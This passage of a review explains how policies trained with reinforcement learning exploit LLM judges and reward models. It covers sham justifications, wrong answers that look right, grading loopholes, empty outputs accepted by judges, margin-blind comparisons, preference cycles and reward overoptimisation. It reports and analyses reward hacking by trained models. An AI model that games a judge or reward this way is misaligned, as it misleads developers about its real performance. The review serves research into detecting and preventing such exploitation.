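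Exposure describes the starting policy, so it does not predict later changes. In a repeat of the first example, the sham justification overtook the claim of an advanced method 20 steps after that claim became common. Once most outputs made the claim, the average acceptance rate approached 61%, and only a pattern that the judge accepted more often than that could still spread. In the original run, the sham justification had already disappeared from the policy's outputs, so it could not overtake the claim.

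All the exploitation happened on hard problems, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of outputs on hard problems and about 65% on easy ones. At those rates, the GRPO formula gives an accepted output an advantage of +2 on hard problems but only +0.73 on easy ones. A pattern that the judge accepts 61% of the time would do slightly worse than average on the easy problems. The hard and easy sets also differed in where their problems came from, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

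Predicting when exploitation will take over is harder than predicting which pattern will lead. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs on coding problems with loopholes in the grading. They defined the onset of exploitation as the first step at which at least half the outputs used a loophole. Some policies that used loopholes more often at the start reached onset later. Onset also depended on the learning rate, the order of the problems and the number of outputs per problem, and varied between repeats of the same run.

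These findings are compatible with those of Lyu and colleagues, who ranked patterns competing within a single run, whereas Deng and colleagues compared runs with different starting policies and training settings. Deng and colleagues could still predict onset fairly well with enough information. They fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and its forecasts of the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of the larger model.

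### Wrong answers that look right

A person can easily spot the patterns in the exposure experiments, but judges can also favour wrong answers that look like honest attempts. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3-4B on its own judgments of its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The model wrote four answers to each problem and judged each one without a reference answer. The training program paired an accepted answer with a rejected one and used DPO to favour the accepted one, so an error in a verdict became an error in a training pair.

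Zhou suppressed the model's step-by-step reasoning, which kept its accuracy low. Over two rounds of training, the judge's pass rate on 1,319 test problems rose from 0.716 to 0.938, while accuracy went from 0.209 to 0.202. The pass rate already exceeded accuracy by about 51 percentage points before training, and training widened the gap by about 23 points.

The judge and the policy were the same model, so the rise could have come from the judge becoming more lenient. Zhou ruled this out by having the original model mark the answers on a subset of the test problems. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after. After training, the wrong answers it accepted were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. Models from other families also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers after it was trained, with Gemma-3-12B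 going from 76% to 92%, so the policy was not just exploiting a quirk of one judge.

In a control experiment, Zhou kept the data and algorithm the same but rewarded correct answers instead of answers the judge approved. Accuracy rose by about three points, and the gap between the judge's pass rate and accuracy hardly changed. The inflation was therefore caused by the judge's reward rather than by DPO alone.

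Simple arithmetic limits how large the gap can become. If A is the policy's accuracy, then

pass rate = A × (share of correct answers accepted) + (1 − A) × (share of wrong answers accepted).

Neither share can exceed 1, so the pass rate can exceed the accuracy A by at most 1 − A. At an accuracy of 0.20 the limit is 0.80, and Zhou observed a gap of 0.735. When the model could reason step by step, its accuracy before training was 0.836, which put the limit at 0.164, and the gap after training was 0.086. The limit holds for any judge, and the experiment shows that training brought the gap close to it when accuracy was low.

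The judge had enough mathematical ability to catch these errors, since it could solve 93% of the problems itself. Telling it to recompute the answer before judging did not help much, as it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted only 1.2%. Seeing a plausible answer first seems to have made the judge more likely to agree with it.

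Exploitation also depended on chance. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points in three of five runs while accuracy stayed about the same. In the other two runs, neither measure changed significantly.

### Judge quality and the gap in ability

One account of exploitation is that a policy becomes more capable than its judge, so the gap in ability between them determines how fast and how far exploitation goes. Another is that the judge's own quality matters most. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) tried to separate the two accounts with 12 combinations of policy and judge, again on grade-school mathematics. The policies had 0.5 or 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges, which stayed fixed during training, had between 0.6 and 8 billion.

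Wang measured judge quality before training as the probability that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one. The depth of exploitation was the rise in the judge's false-positive rate by steps 101 to 150, as a fraction of the largest rise possible. For example, if a judge accepted 20% of wrong answers before training and 60% during those steps, the depth would be 0.5, because the rate rose 40 points out of a possible 80.

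Exploitation was shallower with better judges, with a rank correlation of −0.69 across the 12 combinations (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). With the smaller policy and judges from the Qwen2.5 family, depth fell from 0.98 for the 1.5-billion-parameter judge to 0.82 for the 3-billion one and 0.37 for the 7-billion one. But size did not reliably predict depth across families. Depth was 0.67 for a Llama judge with 8 billion parameters and 0.85 for an OLMo judge with 7 billion.

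One planned comparison of speed went clearly against the gap account. The smaller policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge had a larger gap in the judge's favour than the larger policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge, so exploitation should have been slower. Instead, exploitation reached a depth of 0.5 after roughly 26 steps, compared with roughly 90 for the larger policy. Across all 12 combinations, though, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the gap from that of judge quality, for either speed or depth.

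Only one judge was smaller than its policy, and it solved problems about as well as the policy. The study therefore provides little evidence about a policy that is clearly more capable than its judge, the case Kenton and colleagues studied.

Accuracy on held-out problems peaked less than four percentage points above its starting level in every combination. It fell sharply under some of the weaker judges, and with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen judge the smaller policy dropped from 33% to 9%. When Wang trained both policies with rewards for correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points but the smaller one showed no detectable gain, so flat accuracy in the smaller policy is not by itself a sign of a bad judge. The drop to 9% is much stronger evidence, because accuracy did not fall that way with rewards for correct answers.

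The exploited answers looked like ordinary mistakes. One problem asked how many pictures three people drew in total. The policy correctly worked out that they drew 5, 8 and 28 but gave the total as 31, and the strongest Qwen judge accepted the answer. Of 220 answers that fooled a judge and that Wang had coded by type of error, 127 set the problem up wrongly, 54 contained an arithmetic slip and 28 misread a quantity. Such answers would be hard to catch with an exposure audit, which needs a list of suspicious patterns in advance.

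### Errors that training leaves alone

A judging error can't raise a policy's reward until the policy samples an output that triggers it, so the claim that a policy learns *any* error it can trigger is too strong. Egashira and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned Qwen model, which never wrote "python", so it was unharmed by the checker that ruined the base model's training. Lyu and colleagues saw no exploitation in three runs without planted patterns, even though they used the most vulnerable of their four main judges.

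Other policies do find such errors unaided. Gupta and Joshi report one study in which training collapsed in 5 of 10 runs after the policy discovered worthless outputs, most of them empty, that the judge accepted. They also describe a study that planted eight biases in judges. Policies exploited six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Of the 46 studies in their survey that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, so it is hard to say how often other kinds of model would find the same errors.

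Some errors are hard to trigger reliably. When Egashira and colleagues accepted wrong answers only if their length fell within a certain range, the false-positive rate usually stayed below 30% and training was merely slower. The policy exploited the error more successfully when the range was wider or closer to its usual length of about 300 tokens.

An error must also earn more reward than the policy's other outputs. When the checker accepted wrong answers containing "python" only 80% of the time, training slowed greatly but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the policy stopped exploiting the error and learned almost as well as with the exact checker. This fits the condition that a must exceed q, because an error rewarded half the time loses its advantage once the policy gets more than half of the problems right. Lyu and colleagues saw something similar in a run where the pattern with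 the highest exposure had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the average of 26%. That pattern never became common, and the policy exploited another one.

Even a frequent, consistent error may have little effect if the policy cannot generalise it. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a coding model on 250 Python tasks with the original tests, about three per task, which always accept certain wrong programs. Zhang also trained the same model with a replacement set of about 105 tests per task. Over 400 steps, the model with the original tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward. On held-out tasks it finished only 0.20 points behind, with an upper estimate of 0.75 points.

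Most of the extra reward was there from the start. The share of rewarded programs that failed the larger test set was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference too small to distinguish from no change. Zhang's audit found that about half of these programs were wrong, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as faulty tests. In the terms used earlier, the errors were persistent but not triggerable. Each weak test set let through its own wrong programs, so a mistake that passed on one task usually did not help on another.

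GRPO also did little to favour the wrong programs over correct ones, because both earned the same reward when they passed. In only about 12% of groups with at least one accepted program, all the accepted programs were false positives according to the larger test set. Zhang then trained two other models for 800 steps and again found no growth in exploitation, although the test on one of them could have missed a slow increase.

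## The view that winning comparisons is a different goal from improving

Suppose a judge compares a policy's travel advice with a rival's and always picks the better answer. On nine out of ten prompts, the policy's answer is 1 point better because it is a little livelier. On the tenth, it is 20 points worse because it recommends a train that does not exist. The policy wins 90% of its comparisons, but its answers are on average 1.1 points worse than the rival's (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1).

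On the third view, exploitation needs no bias in the judge. The simplest reason is that a verdict leaves out the margin.

### Verdicts without margins

A win earns the same reward whether the margin is 1 point or 20, so a win rate above 50% shows only that the policy is ahead more often than it is behind. On a quality scale from 0 to 100, a policy could win 90% of its comparisons by tiny margins, lose the rest by nearly 100 points, and be almost 10 points worse on average. Repeating the comparisons would not help, because the judge's verdicts are already correct.

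Chen and colleagues prove that such verdicts may not even show whether a small change makes a policy better or worse. Their example has two equally common prompts, say a medical question and a travel question, and one adjustable setting. In one world, raising the setting by a unit adds 3 points of quality to the medical answer and takes 1 from the travel answer, an average gain of 1. In another world, it adds 1 point to the medical answer and takes 3 from the travel answer, an average loss of 1.

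In both worlds, an exact judge always picks the higher setting on the medical question and always rejects it on the travel question. No method that learns from these verdicts can tell the worlds apart, so in at least one of them it will get the direction wrong at least half the time. The same is true if the judge errs at a fixed rate.

The win rate is more informative when the judge is smooth, meaning that its accuracy falls as the gap closes. If the setting rises by 0.1 in the first world, the gaps are +0.3 and −0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the new setting wins 57.4% of the time on the medical question and 47.5% on the travel question, or 52.5% overall. In the second world, it wins 52.5% and 42.6%, or 47.5% overall. The win rate is now above 50% in the world where the average gap is positive and below 50% in the world where it is negative. For small gaps, the chance of winning is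 about one half plus a constant times the gap, so the win rate over many prompts depends on the average gap.

This no longer works for large gaps, because the Bradley–Terry curve flattens as the gap grows. Losing by 20 units lowers the win rate hardly more than losing by 5. If the points in the opening example are Bradley–Terry units, the policy still wins 66% of its comparisons. If both gaps were 100 times smaller, it would win 49.7%, and the verdicts would correctly favour its rival. Its win rate crosses 50% when the gaps are about +0.22 and −4.35.

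Small training steps do not guarantee small gaps in quality between the answers being compared. Chen and colleagues' result assumes that quality on each prompt changes gradually with the policy's parameters. But a language model samples its answers, and two samples from the same policy can differ widely. One might name a real train and the other an imaginary one. So even if a small step leaves the old and new policies nearly identical, their sampled answers can still be far apart in quality.

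The judge must also be equally sharp on every prompt. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, study a version of the Bradley–Terry model in which each prompt has its own noise scale q:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)/q)).

Verdicts then reveal only the gap divided by q. Suppose q is 4 on the medical question and 1 on the travel question. In the first world, raising the setting by 0.1 still improves the policy on average, but the new setting wins only 51.9% of the time on the medical question and 47.5% on the travel question. Its overall win rate is 49.7%, so training would reject the improvement.

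### Training with and without margins

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove a related result about choosing between whole models. Two developers may agree on the better output for every prompt but disagree about which prompts matter most. Their comparison data are then identical, so any algorithm that uses only those data must pick the same model for both, even if they want different ones. In the paper's example, one model wins on two of three prompts by 0.2 points each, while the other wins on the third by 100 points because it avoids a medical error.

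They also doubt that win frequencies measure how important an improvement is. People would almost always prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The Bradley–Terry formula would treat these two improvements as equally large. Most datasets also contain only one verdict per pair, which is too few to estimate a frequency.

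Whitfill and Slocum tested how much this matters in practice by comparing ordinary DPO with a version that also learns from the size of each preference. In the smallest test, people compared two models' differing answers to three prompts and stated how much they would pay for each improvement. They then said which model they preferred overall. Over 401 trials, DPO put more weight on the preferred model 83% of the time, and the version that used the stated amounts did so 90% of the time. In the 48 trials where the methods disagreed, DPO matched the person's overall preference only a third of the time.

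In a larger test, Whitfill and Slocum trained Mistral-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, on simulated preferences. A reward model's score stood in for true quality, so they could measure quality exactly. DPO used only which output in each pair scored higher, while the other method used the difference between the scores. Training on the differences raised the average score 50% more than DPO did. It had raised the score more after 2,000 steps than DPO had after more than 14,000.

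The third test used real preferences, again with stated payments. On held-out pairs, the two trained models favoured the preferred answer about equally often (51.1% for DPO and 51.6% for the other method). DPO favoured it more often than the other method when it was better in style (66.7% against 55.6%), but less often when it was better in substance (44.8% against 47.2%). We would expect this pattern if DPO treats every win as equally valuable.

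These are the only results here that show margin-blindness in trained policies, and the effect is milder than in the opening example. In the simulated test, ignoring margins reduced DPO's improvement over the starting model but did not make it worse than that model. The two methods also use different loss functions, which may account for some of the difference between them. In theory, a win rate could rise while average quality falls purely because verdicts omit margins, but these results don't show that happening.

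### Outputs that are hard to judge

In the earlier example of Thurstone's model, the judge's error had the same spread for every output, but a policy may be able to change that spread. A proof in unfamiliar notation or a vague answer about Paris might seem excellent to the judge on one reading and poor on the next. If the errors still average zero, the judge has no bias for or against such an output.

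Let s and t be the standard deviations of the errors on A and B. If the errors are independent and normally distributed,

P(A beats B) = F((a − b) / √(s² + t²)),

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose that A is one unit worse than B and both spreads are 0.5. A then wins F(−1/0.71), or about 8% of the time. If A's spread rises to 3 while B's stays at 0.5, A wins F(−1/3.04), or about 37% of the time, although its true quality is the same as before.

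| Spread of A's error | A is 1 unit worse | A is equal | A is 1 unit better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8% | 50% | 92% |
| 1 | 19% | 50% | 81% |
| 3 | 37% | 50% | 63% |
| 10 | 46% | 50% | 54% |

If training produced the rise from 8% to 37%, it would count as exploitation, because the higher win rate would persist over any number of retests while a gold evaluator would find no improvement. A policy could not exploit random flips at a constant rate in this way. The verdicts alone could not reveal the exploitation, because the policy could also reach 37% with its spread still at 0.5 by narrowing the true gap from 1 unit to 0.23.

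However, if the judge's errors on two outputs are independent and each is symmetric around zero, they can bring the worse output's chance of winning close to one half but never above it. Let g be the amount by which A is truly worse than B, and let D be the judge's error on A minus its error on B. A wins when D is greater than g. D is also symmetric around zero, so it is above g exactly as often as it is below −g. These two events cannot happen together, so each has a probability of at most one half. The limit still holds if the judge flips a coin when D equals g.

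The proof requires the judge's errors to be symmetric, and an average error of zero is not enough. Suppose an answer contains a serious flaw that the judge notices 20% of the time. The judge overrates the answer by 1.5 units when it misses the flaw and underrates the answer by 6 when it notices the flaw, so the average error is zero (0.8 × 1.5 − 0.2 × 6 = 0). If the answer is actually one unit worse than a rival that the judge rates accurately, it still wins whenever the judge misses the flaw, which is 80% of the time.

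When the judge's errors are symmetric, noise instead hurts the stronger side. In the table, the win probability of an output that is one unit better falls from 92% to 63% when the spread of the judge's errors on it rises from 0.5 to 3. A policy trained against a fixed opponent therefore gains from being hard to judge if the opponent is stronger, and from being clear if the opponent is weaker. When a policy competes with its own outputs, being hard to judge helps the outputs that are worse than average and hurts those that are better.

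None of the training experiments described so far measured whether a policy's outputs became harder to judge, so for trained policies the only support for this mechanism is calculation. A direct test would have the judge compare the same pairs of outputs more than once throughout training and check whether its verdicts disagreed with each other more often as the policy's win rate rose.

### One prize for many competitors

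The incentive is stronger when many outputs compete and only the winner earns a reward. Suppose eight outputs are equally good. The judge forms one impression of each and picks the one that seems best. If the judge's errors have the same spread for every output, each output wins 12.5% of the time. If the spread is 3 for one output and 0.5 for the other seven, the output with the larger spread wins about 41% of the time.

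The uncertain output also comes last about 41% of the time, but coming last is penalized no more than coming second. A worse output can therefore win more than an equal share, which the 50% ceiling prevented. An output that is one unit worse than the other seven wins about 0.2% of the time when its spread is 0.5 and about 29% when its spread is 3, more than twice the equal share of 12.5%.

Rewarding an output by the share of comparisons it wins does not have this effect. The uncertain output is as likely to finish near the bottom as near the top, so if it is equal in quality, it still wins half its comparisons on average. Knockout rounds also remove the advantage if the judge's errors are independent between matches. The uncertain output then has a 50% chance of winning each match and a 12.5% chance of winning three in a row. If the judge's impressions stay the same across matches, the latter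 figure returns to 41%.

Economists have studied similar incentives among people. In *Reward Design in Risk-Taking Contests*, Nutz and Zhang (2021) analyse a game in which every player starts with the same stake. Each stake moves up and down at random, out of sight of the other players, and anyone who reaches zero is out. Each player decides when to stop, and the final stakes determine ranks and prizes. For eight players with starting stakes of 100 and a fair gamble, Nutz and Zhang's formulas give the following results when no player can gain by changing strategy.

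| Prizes | Range of final stakes | Median | Average | Average of the best player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything to the winner | 0 to 800 | 6 | 100 | 427 |
| In proportion to the number of rivals beaten | 0 to 200 | 100 | 100 | 178 |

When the winner takes everything, half of the players finish with about 6 or less. The average is still 100 because the gamble is fair. If the gamble is slightly unfavourable, players lose more on average the longer they gamble, and Nutz and Zhang cite an earlier result by Seel and Strack that even a small downward drift can cause large losses for the average player. More equal prizes reduce those losses. Giving everything to the winner is still best for someone who cares only about the top result, such as a firm that will build only the winning entry in a design competition.

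The second row of the table is closer to ordinary comparison training, and it also encourages some gambling. If all the others kept their 100, a player who gambled for 101 would reach it about 99% of the time and otherwise lose everything. That player would win almost every comparison by a tiny margin and occasionally lose by an enormous one, much like the policy with the imaginary train. Average pairwise win rate rewards this lopsided risk, although it doesn't generally reward symmetric spread.

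The theory is only a guide to training, because it describes players who choose the best strategy available, whereas a training algorithm makes small changes in response to recent rewards. The risks in this game also change the players' actual results, not only how a judge perceives them.

A contest can favour weaker competitors even if nobody tries to take risks. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (Aldous, 2019) simulated forecasting tournaments in which contestants gave probabilities for 100 events. The penalty for each forecast was the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), and the contestant with the lowest total won. This scoring rule is fair in that the most accurate probabilities have the lowest expected penalty.

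When two contestants competed, the better forecaster usually won. Someone who knew the true probabilities beat a forecaster with a typical error of 0.05 in 73% of tournaments, and one with a typical error of 0.1 in 87%. Aldous then entered 300 contestants, with typical errors spread evenly from 0 to 0.3. The winner was most often around the 100th most accurate, and the very best forecasters never won.

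The best forecasters give nearly identical answers, so they receive nearly the same score. Less accurate forecasters err in many different directions, and with enough of them, a few will err towards the actual outcomes by chance. For example, if every event has a true probability of 0.5, a perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. A contestant who guesses 0.4 or 0.6 at random has an expected score of 26 with a standard deviation of 0.98, so about 15 of every hundred such contestants would beat the perfect forecaster.

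A winner's luck does not carry over to the next tournament, so a retest would expose it. But training that rewarded only the winner of each tournament would keep reinforcing moderately inaccurate forecasting, because that style produces the most winners.

The paradox depends on the field of contestants. When Aldous made even the best forecasters inaccurate, with typical errors from 0.15 to 0.45, better forecasters were again more likely to win. The contestants' errors are also independent in the simulation. Real forecasters share evidence and tend to err together, and outputs from a single policy also tend to err together. This would leave fewer lucky outliers.

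### Preferences that form a cycle

There may be no best output if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) point out in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* that a group's preferences can form a cycle like this even if every member is consistent. For example, if one rater ranks three answers A, B, C; another ranks them B, C, A; and a third ranks them C, A, B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

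A policy that moves from A to C, then to B and back to A beats its previous version 67% of the time at every step but ends where it began. If each step also lowered quality slightly, by too little to change any rater's mind, the policy would end at a worse version of A. A developer who compared each version only with the previous one would think the policy had clearly improved three times.

Bradley–Terry scores cannot represent this cycle, because no three numbers can satisfy a > b, b > c and c > a. A reward model fitted to such preferences has to distort some of them. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites cycles in human preference data and notes that the resulting policy then depends heavily on which pairs the training data contain.

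Theorists have proposed several definitions of the best option for such cases. A *Condorcet winner* beats every other option more than half the time. It is the natural choice when it exists, but the cycle above has none. The *Borda winner* has the highest win rate against a randomly drawn option. A *von Neumann winner* is a random mixture of options that wins at least half the time against every option. In the cycle, choosing A, B and C with equal probability is a von Neumann winner.

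Condorcet winners are often missing in practice. Dudík and colleagues drew sets of ranking methods from a collection of 136 used in web search research and simulated users' clicks. The probability that a set had a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the number of methods in it increased. Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015), in *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, warn that a learning algorithm that assumes such a winner may never reach a decision if there isn't one.

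A von Neumann winner, by contrast, always exists. The proof uses a game in which two players each choose an option, and each player's payoff is the probability of winning the comparison minus the probability of losing it. The payoffs sum to zero, so by von Neumann's minimax theorem the game has a value. One player can guarantee at least this payoff by choosing at random in the right proportions, and the other can keep the first from getting more. Both players have the same options, so neither has an advantage and the value must be zero. Some mixture of options therefore guarantees a payoff of at least zero against every option, which means it wins at least half the time.

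### How copies change the winner

The Borda winner can change when someone adds a copy of an existing option. Suppose A beats B 60% of the time and C 60% of the time, and B beats C 75% of the time.

| Options compared | A's average win rate | B's average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60% | 57.5% |
| A, B, C and a copy of C | 60% | 63.3% |

Adding a copy of C makes B the Borda winner instead of A, even though C is the weakest option and A still beats all the others. B benefits because it beats C by a wide margin, and that margin now counts twice. A is still the Condorcet winner, and a Condorcet winner is always the von Neumann winner too.

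This matters for language models because reward models rank outputs in the same way. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) presents a theorem that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks the outputs to a prompt by their Borda scores if it has unlimited data and can give each output any score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each output equals the observed one. An output's predicted average win rate rises with its score, so the scores must put the outputs in the same order as the observed averages. In the example, the copy of C would therefore lead the reward model to score B above A.

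Language models often produce near-copies by rewording one answer in many ways. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding near-copies can substantially change the scores from the standard fitting method. In their test, which used answers to a single prompt and language models as judges, near-copies affected the standard method much more than a variant that gives less weight to answers resembling others.

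When training compares a policy's outputs with one another, the reward for one output can change when the others change. If the policy writes many versions of a weak answer, the outputs that beat that answer by the widest margin gain the most reward, even if they lose to a better answer. Procaccia and colleagues' experiment showed this effect in reward models but did not test whether a policy trained on those models becomes worse.

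Taking majority votes before training does not remove the problem. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model then ranks outputs by how many others they beat in a majority vote, however narrowly. Social choice theorists call the top output under this rule the *Copeland winner*. Dudík and colleagues show that copies can change the Copeland winner too.

Some newer methods, called Nash learning from human feedback, aim instead for the von Neumann winner, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time. This guarantee holds even with copies or cyclic preferences, although the policy must keep choosing at random if no single output beats all the others. Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, show that standard step-by-step methods for finding such a policy can become exponentially less efficient as the penalty for moving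 away from the starting model weakens. They propose a method that avoids this by exploring more.

A policy that no other policy can beat may still fall far short of the best average quality, because it too learns from comparisons that show which output won but not by how much. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures the shortfall as the worst-case ratio between the highest achievable average utility and the trained policy's average utility. If people choose the least appealing option over the most appealing one 1% of the time, Nash learning guarantees a ratio of at most about 2.34, so in the worst case the policy could deliver less than half the available utility. No method that uses only comparisons can guarantee a substantially better ratio, and the usual method of training against a reward model has a worse one.

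### How often judges contradict themselves

Language-model judges produce cycles. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had judges compare three models' answers to the same instructions, showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, the preferences were inconsistent on about 4% of instructions when the three models differed clearly in ability, and on 8.5% when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% whichever models it compared. A judge that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo was barely more consistent than chance.

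Part of the inconsistency came from the judges' position bias, which averaging does not fully remove. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced cycles on instructions where swapping the order of the answers never changed its preference. Asking it to reason step by step made it less sensitive to position but increased the number of cycles. Both judges are several years old, and current models may do better.

Cycles on individual prompts do not necessarily produce cycles between policies. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found no case in which model A beat B, B beat C and C beat A when they averaged over all the instructions and both presentation orders. Such cycles appeared only rarely when they showed each pair in a single random order.

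Xu and colleagues did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo, acting as the judge, rated its own answers level with GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o beat Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such differences reordered the models when the opponent changed. When they ranked the 20 models by win rate against each model in turn, only 20% kept the same position in every ranking.

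Xu and colleagues observed cycles in judges' verdicts but did not train a policy, so their results do not show a policy moving through such a cycle. With judges as consistent as GPT-4-Turbo, a policy is more likely to raise its win rate by a few points against one particular opponent but not against another.

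## How a reward model turns random label noise into fixed errors

The first two views differ on whether the judge's errors change from one comparison to the next. Errors that change average out, but a policy can learn to trigger errors that recur. Training with a reward model falls between these cases because it relies on verdicts that developers recorded once. A verdict that was wrong by chance stays wrong throughout training.

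### The lucky output

Suppose a policy can write 1,000 equally good outputs, and the judge compares each of them ten times with an equally good rival. Each output has a 50% chance of winning each comparison. The probability that it wins all ten is 1/1,024, so on average about one of the thousand outputs wins all ten and about ten more win nine. If the developers use these records as scores, training makes the policy always produce the output that won all ten, even though that output would win only about half of any new comparisons with its rival.

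The policy has exploited the judge's recorded comparisons rather than the judge itself. If it had trained against the live judge, the lucky output would have lost about half of its later comparisons and its advantage would have faded. A judge's bias toward long answers persists, because a long answer that won undeserved comparisons the first time keeps winning them when the judge repeats them.

Luck does no harm here because all the outputs are equally good. But if we add a better output that beats its rival 70% of the time, it will win about seven of its ten comparisons, while about 55 of the ordinary outputs will win eight or more. Training will then almost certainly favour an ordinary output. With 100 comparisons each, the better output will win about 70, and the chance that any ordinary output does as well is about 4%.

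When two outputs have been compared only a few times, fitting scores with the Bradley–Terry formula can magnify the error from a wrong label. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, give an example with three outputs whose true qualities are 1, 0 and 0. The judge compares the first with the second 1,000 times, but the first with the third only once. The third output has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. If it wins, raising its score further above the first's always makes the observed result more probable under the formula, so the best fit puts the third infinitely far above the first. A policy trained on those scores with no other constraint then always produces the third output.

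Stopping the fit early helps. Zhu and colleagues show that after one small step from equal scores, the gap between two outputs' scores depends only on each output's wins minus its losses. The first output has about 731 wins and 270 losses, a difference of +461, and the third has a difference of +1, so the first ends up far ahead. This may explain why reward models often work best after only one or two passes through the data. But the same rule can put a mediocre output with many comparisons above an excellent one with few.

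Zhu and colleagues tested the effect on language models. They used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the measure of true quality and randomly sampled verdicts from those scores using the Bradley–Terry formula. They then fitted smaller reward models to the verdicts and trained policies against them. With the standard fit, true quality began to fall within a few thousand steps. It kept rising when they gradually replaced the recorded verdicts with each smaller model's own predictions, which reduces the influence of rare comparisons. This suggests that overfitting to the recorded verdicts caused much of the decline, although Zhu and colleagues note that bias in preference data may also contribute to such declines.

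### When luck averages out

A reward model usually learns to score features rather than individual outputs, so a verdict on one output also changes the scores of similar outputs. Suppose a feature has no effect on quality, and n comparisons each compare an output that has the feature with one that doesn't. By chance, the feature will typically get a score of about 2/√n Bradley–Terry units, either positive or negative. That is 0.02 units after 10,000 comparisons, 0.2 after 100 and 0.6 after ten.

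Training favours the luckiest features over typical ones. Among 1,000 worthless features with 100 comparisons each, the luckiest will score about 0.65, so the reward model will predict that it wins 66% of the time. Random errors in the labels have then become a fixed error in the reward model, and a policy that can add this feature to its outputs earns the undeserved reward repeatedly, even on prompts that the raters never saw.

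In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) analyse when random flips do little harm. They treat the training examples as two clusters in the model's internal representation, with opposite answers preferred in each. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model makes almost no mistakes on new examples even when the flip rate is fairly close to one half. If the clusters are loose, the number of examples needed grows at least as fast as 1/(γ²(1 − 2e)²), where γ measures how tight they are and e is the flip rate. The factor 1/(1 − 2e)² also appears in the earlier flip calculation.

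Im and Li also trained Llama-3.1-8B on statements about how an AI might behave, with up to half of the labels flipped. The model stayed accurate with more flipped labels for a behaviour whose clusters were 18.3 units apart than for one whose clusters were 5.1 units apart. But these tests used new examples similar to the training data, and a policy trained against a reward model produces outputs less and less like that model's training data.

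Liu and colleagues explain that a reward model may predict held-out verdicts accurately, but those verdicts concern outputs like the ones in the original data. Training shifts the policy toward outputs that were rare or absent there, especially those the reward model overrates. Suppose it badly overrates one output in 10,000. A test on 1,000 random outputs has about a 10% chance of including such an output, whereas choosing the highest-scoring of 10,000 samples will find one about 63% of the time.

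### Optimising against a fitted score

*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) describes a 2023 study in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect. They used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters so that they could measure true quality directly. They then fitted other reward models to its verdicts and optimised against them. As the policy moved away from its starting point, gold reward first rose and then fell. The rise was roughly proportional to √K, where K is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the policy's output distribution is from the original one. Choosing the best of 16 samples gives a K of about 1.8, and choosing the best of 8,192 gives about 8.

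This decline, known as *overoptimisation*, does not require noisy labels. The verdicts always favoured the output with the higher gold-model score, so they contained no random errors. But a reward model fitted to a limited number of correct verdicts still scores some outputs too highly, and optimisation moves the policy towards those outputs.

Aouad and colleagues ask how the achievable gain depends on the number of comparisons, M, with and without noise. In their model, each possible response has a true quality drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They prove that the average gain over the starting policy is at most

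σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the probability that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. The gain is limited either by how far the policy moves or by how many relevant responses the data cover. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in line with log(pM), since moving the policy further risks overoptimisation.

The same upper bound holds whether the verdicts are exact or follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable choice of comparisons achieves a gain of the same order in both cases, although noise can reduce the guaranteed fraction of the bound. The gain therefore grows with more data at a similar, slow rate whether or not the labels are noisy. If p is 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the upper bound only from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

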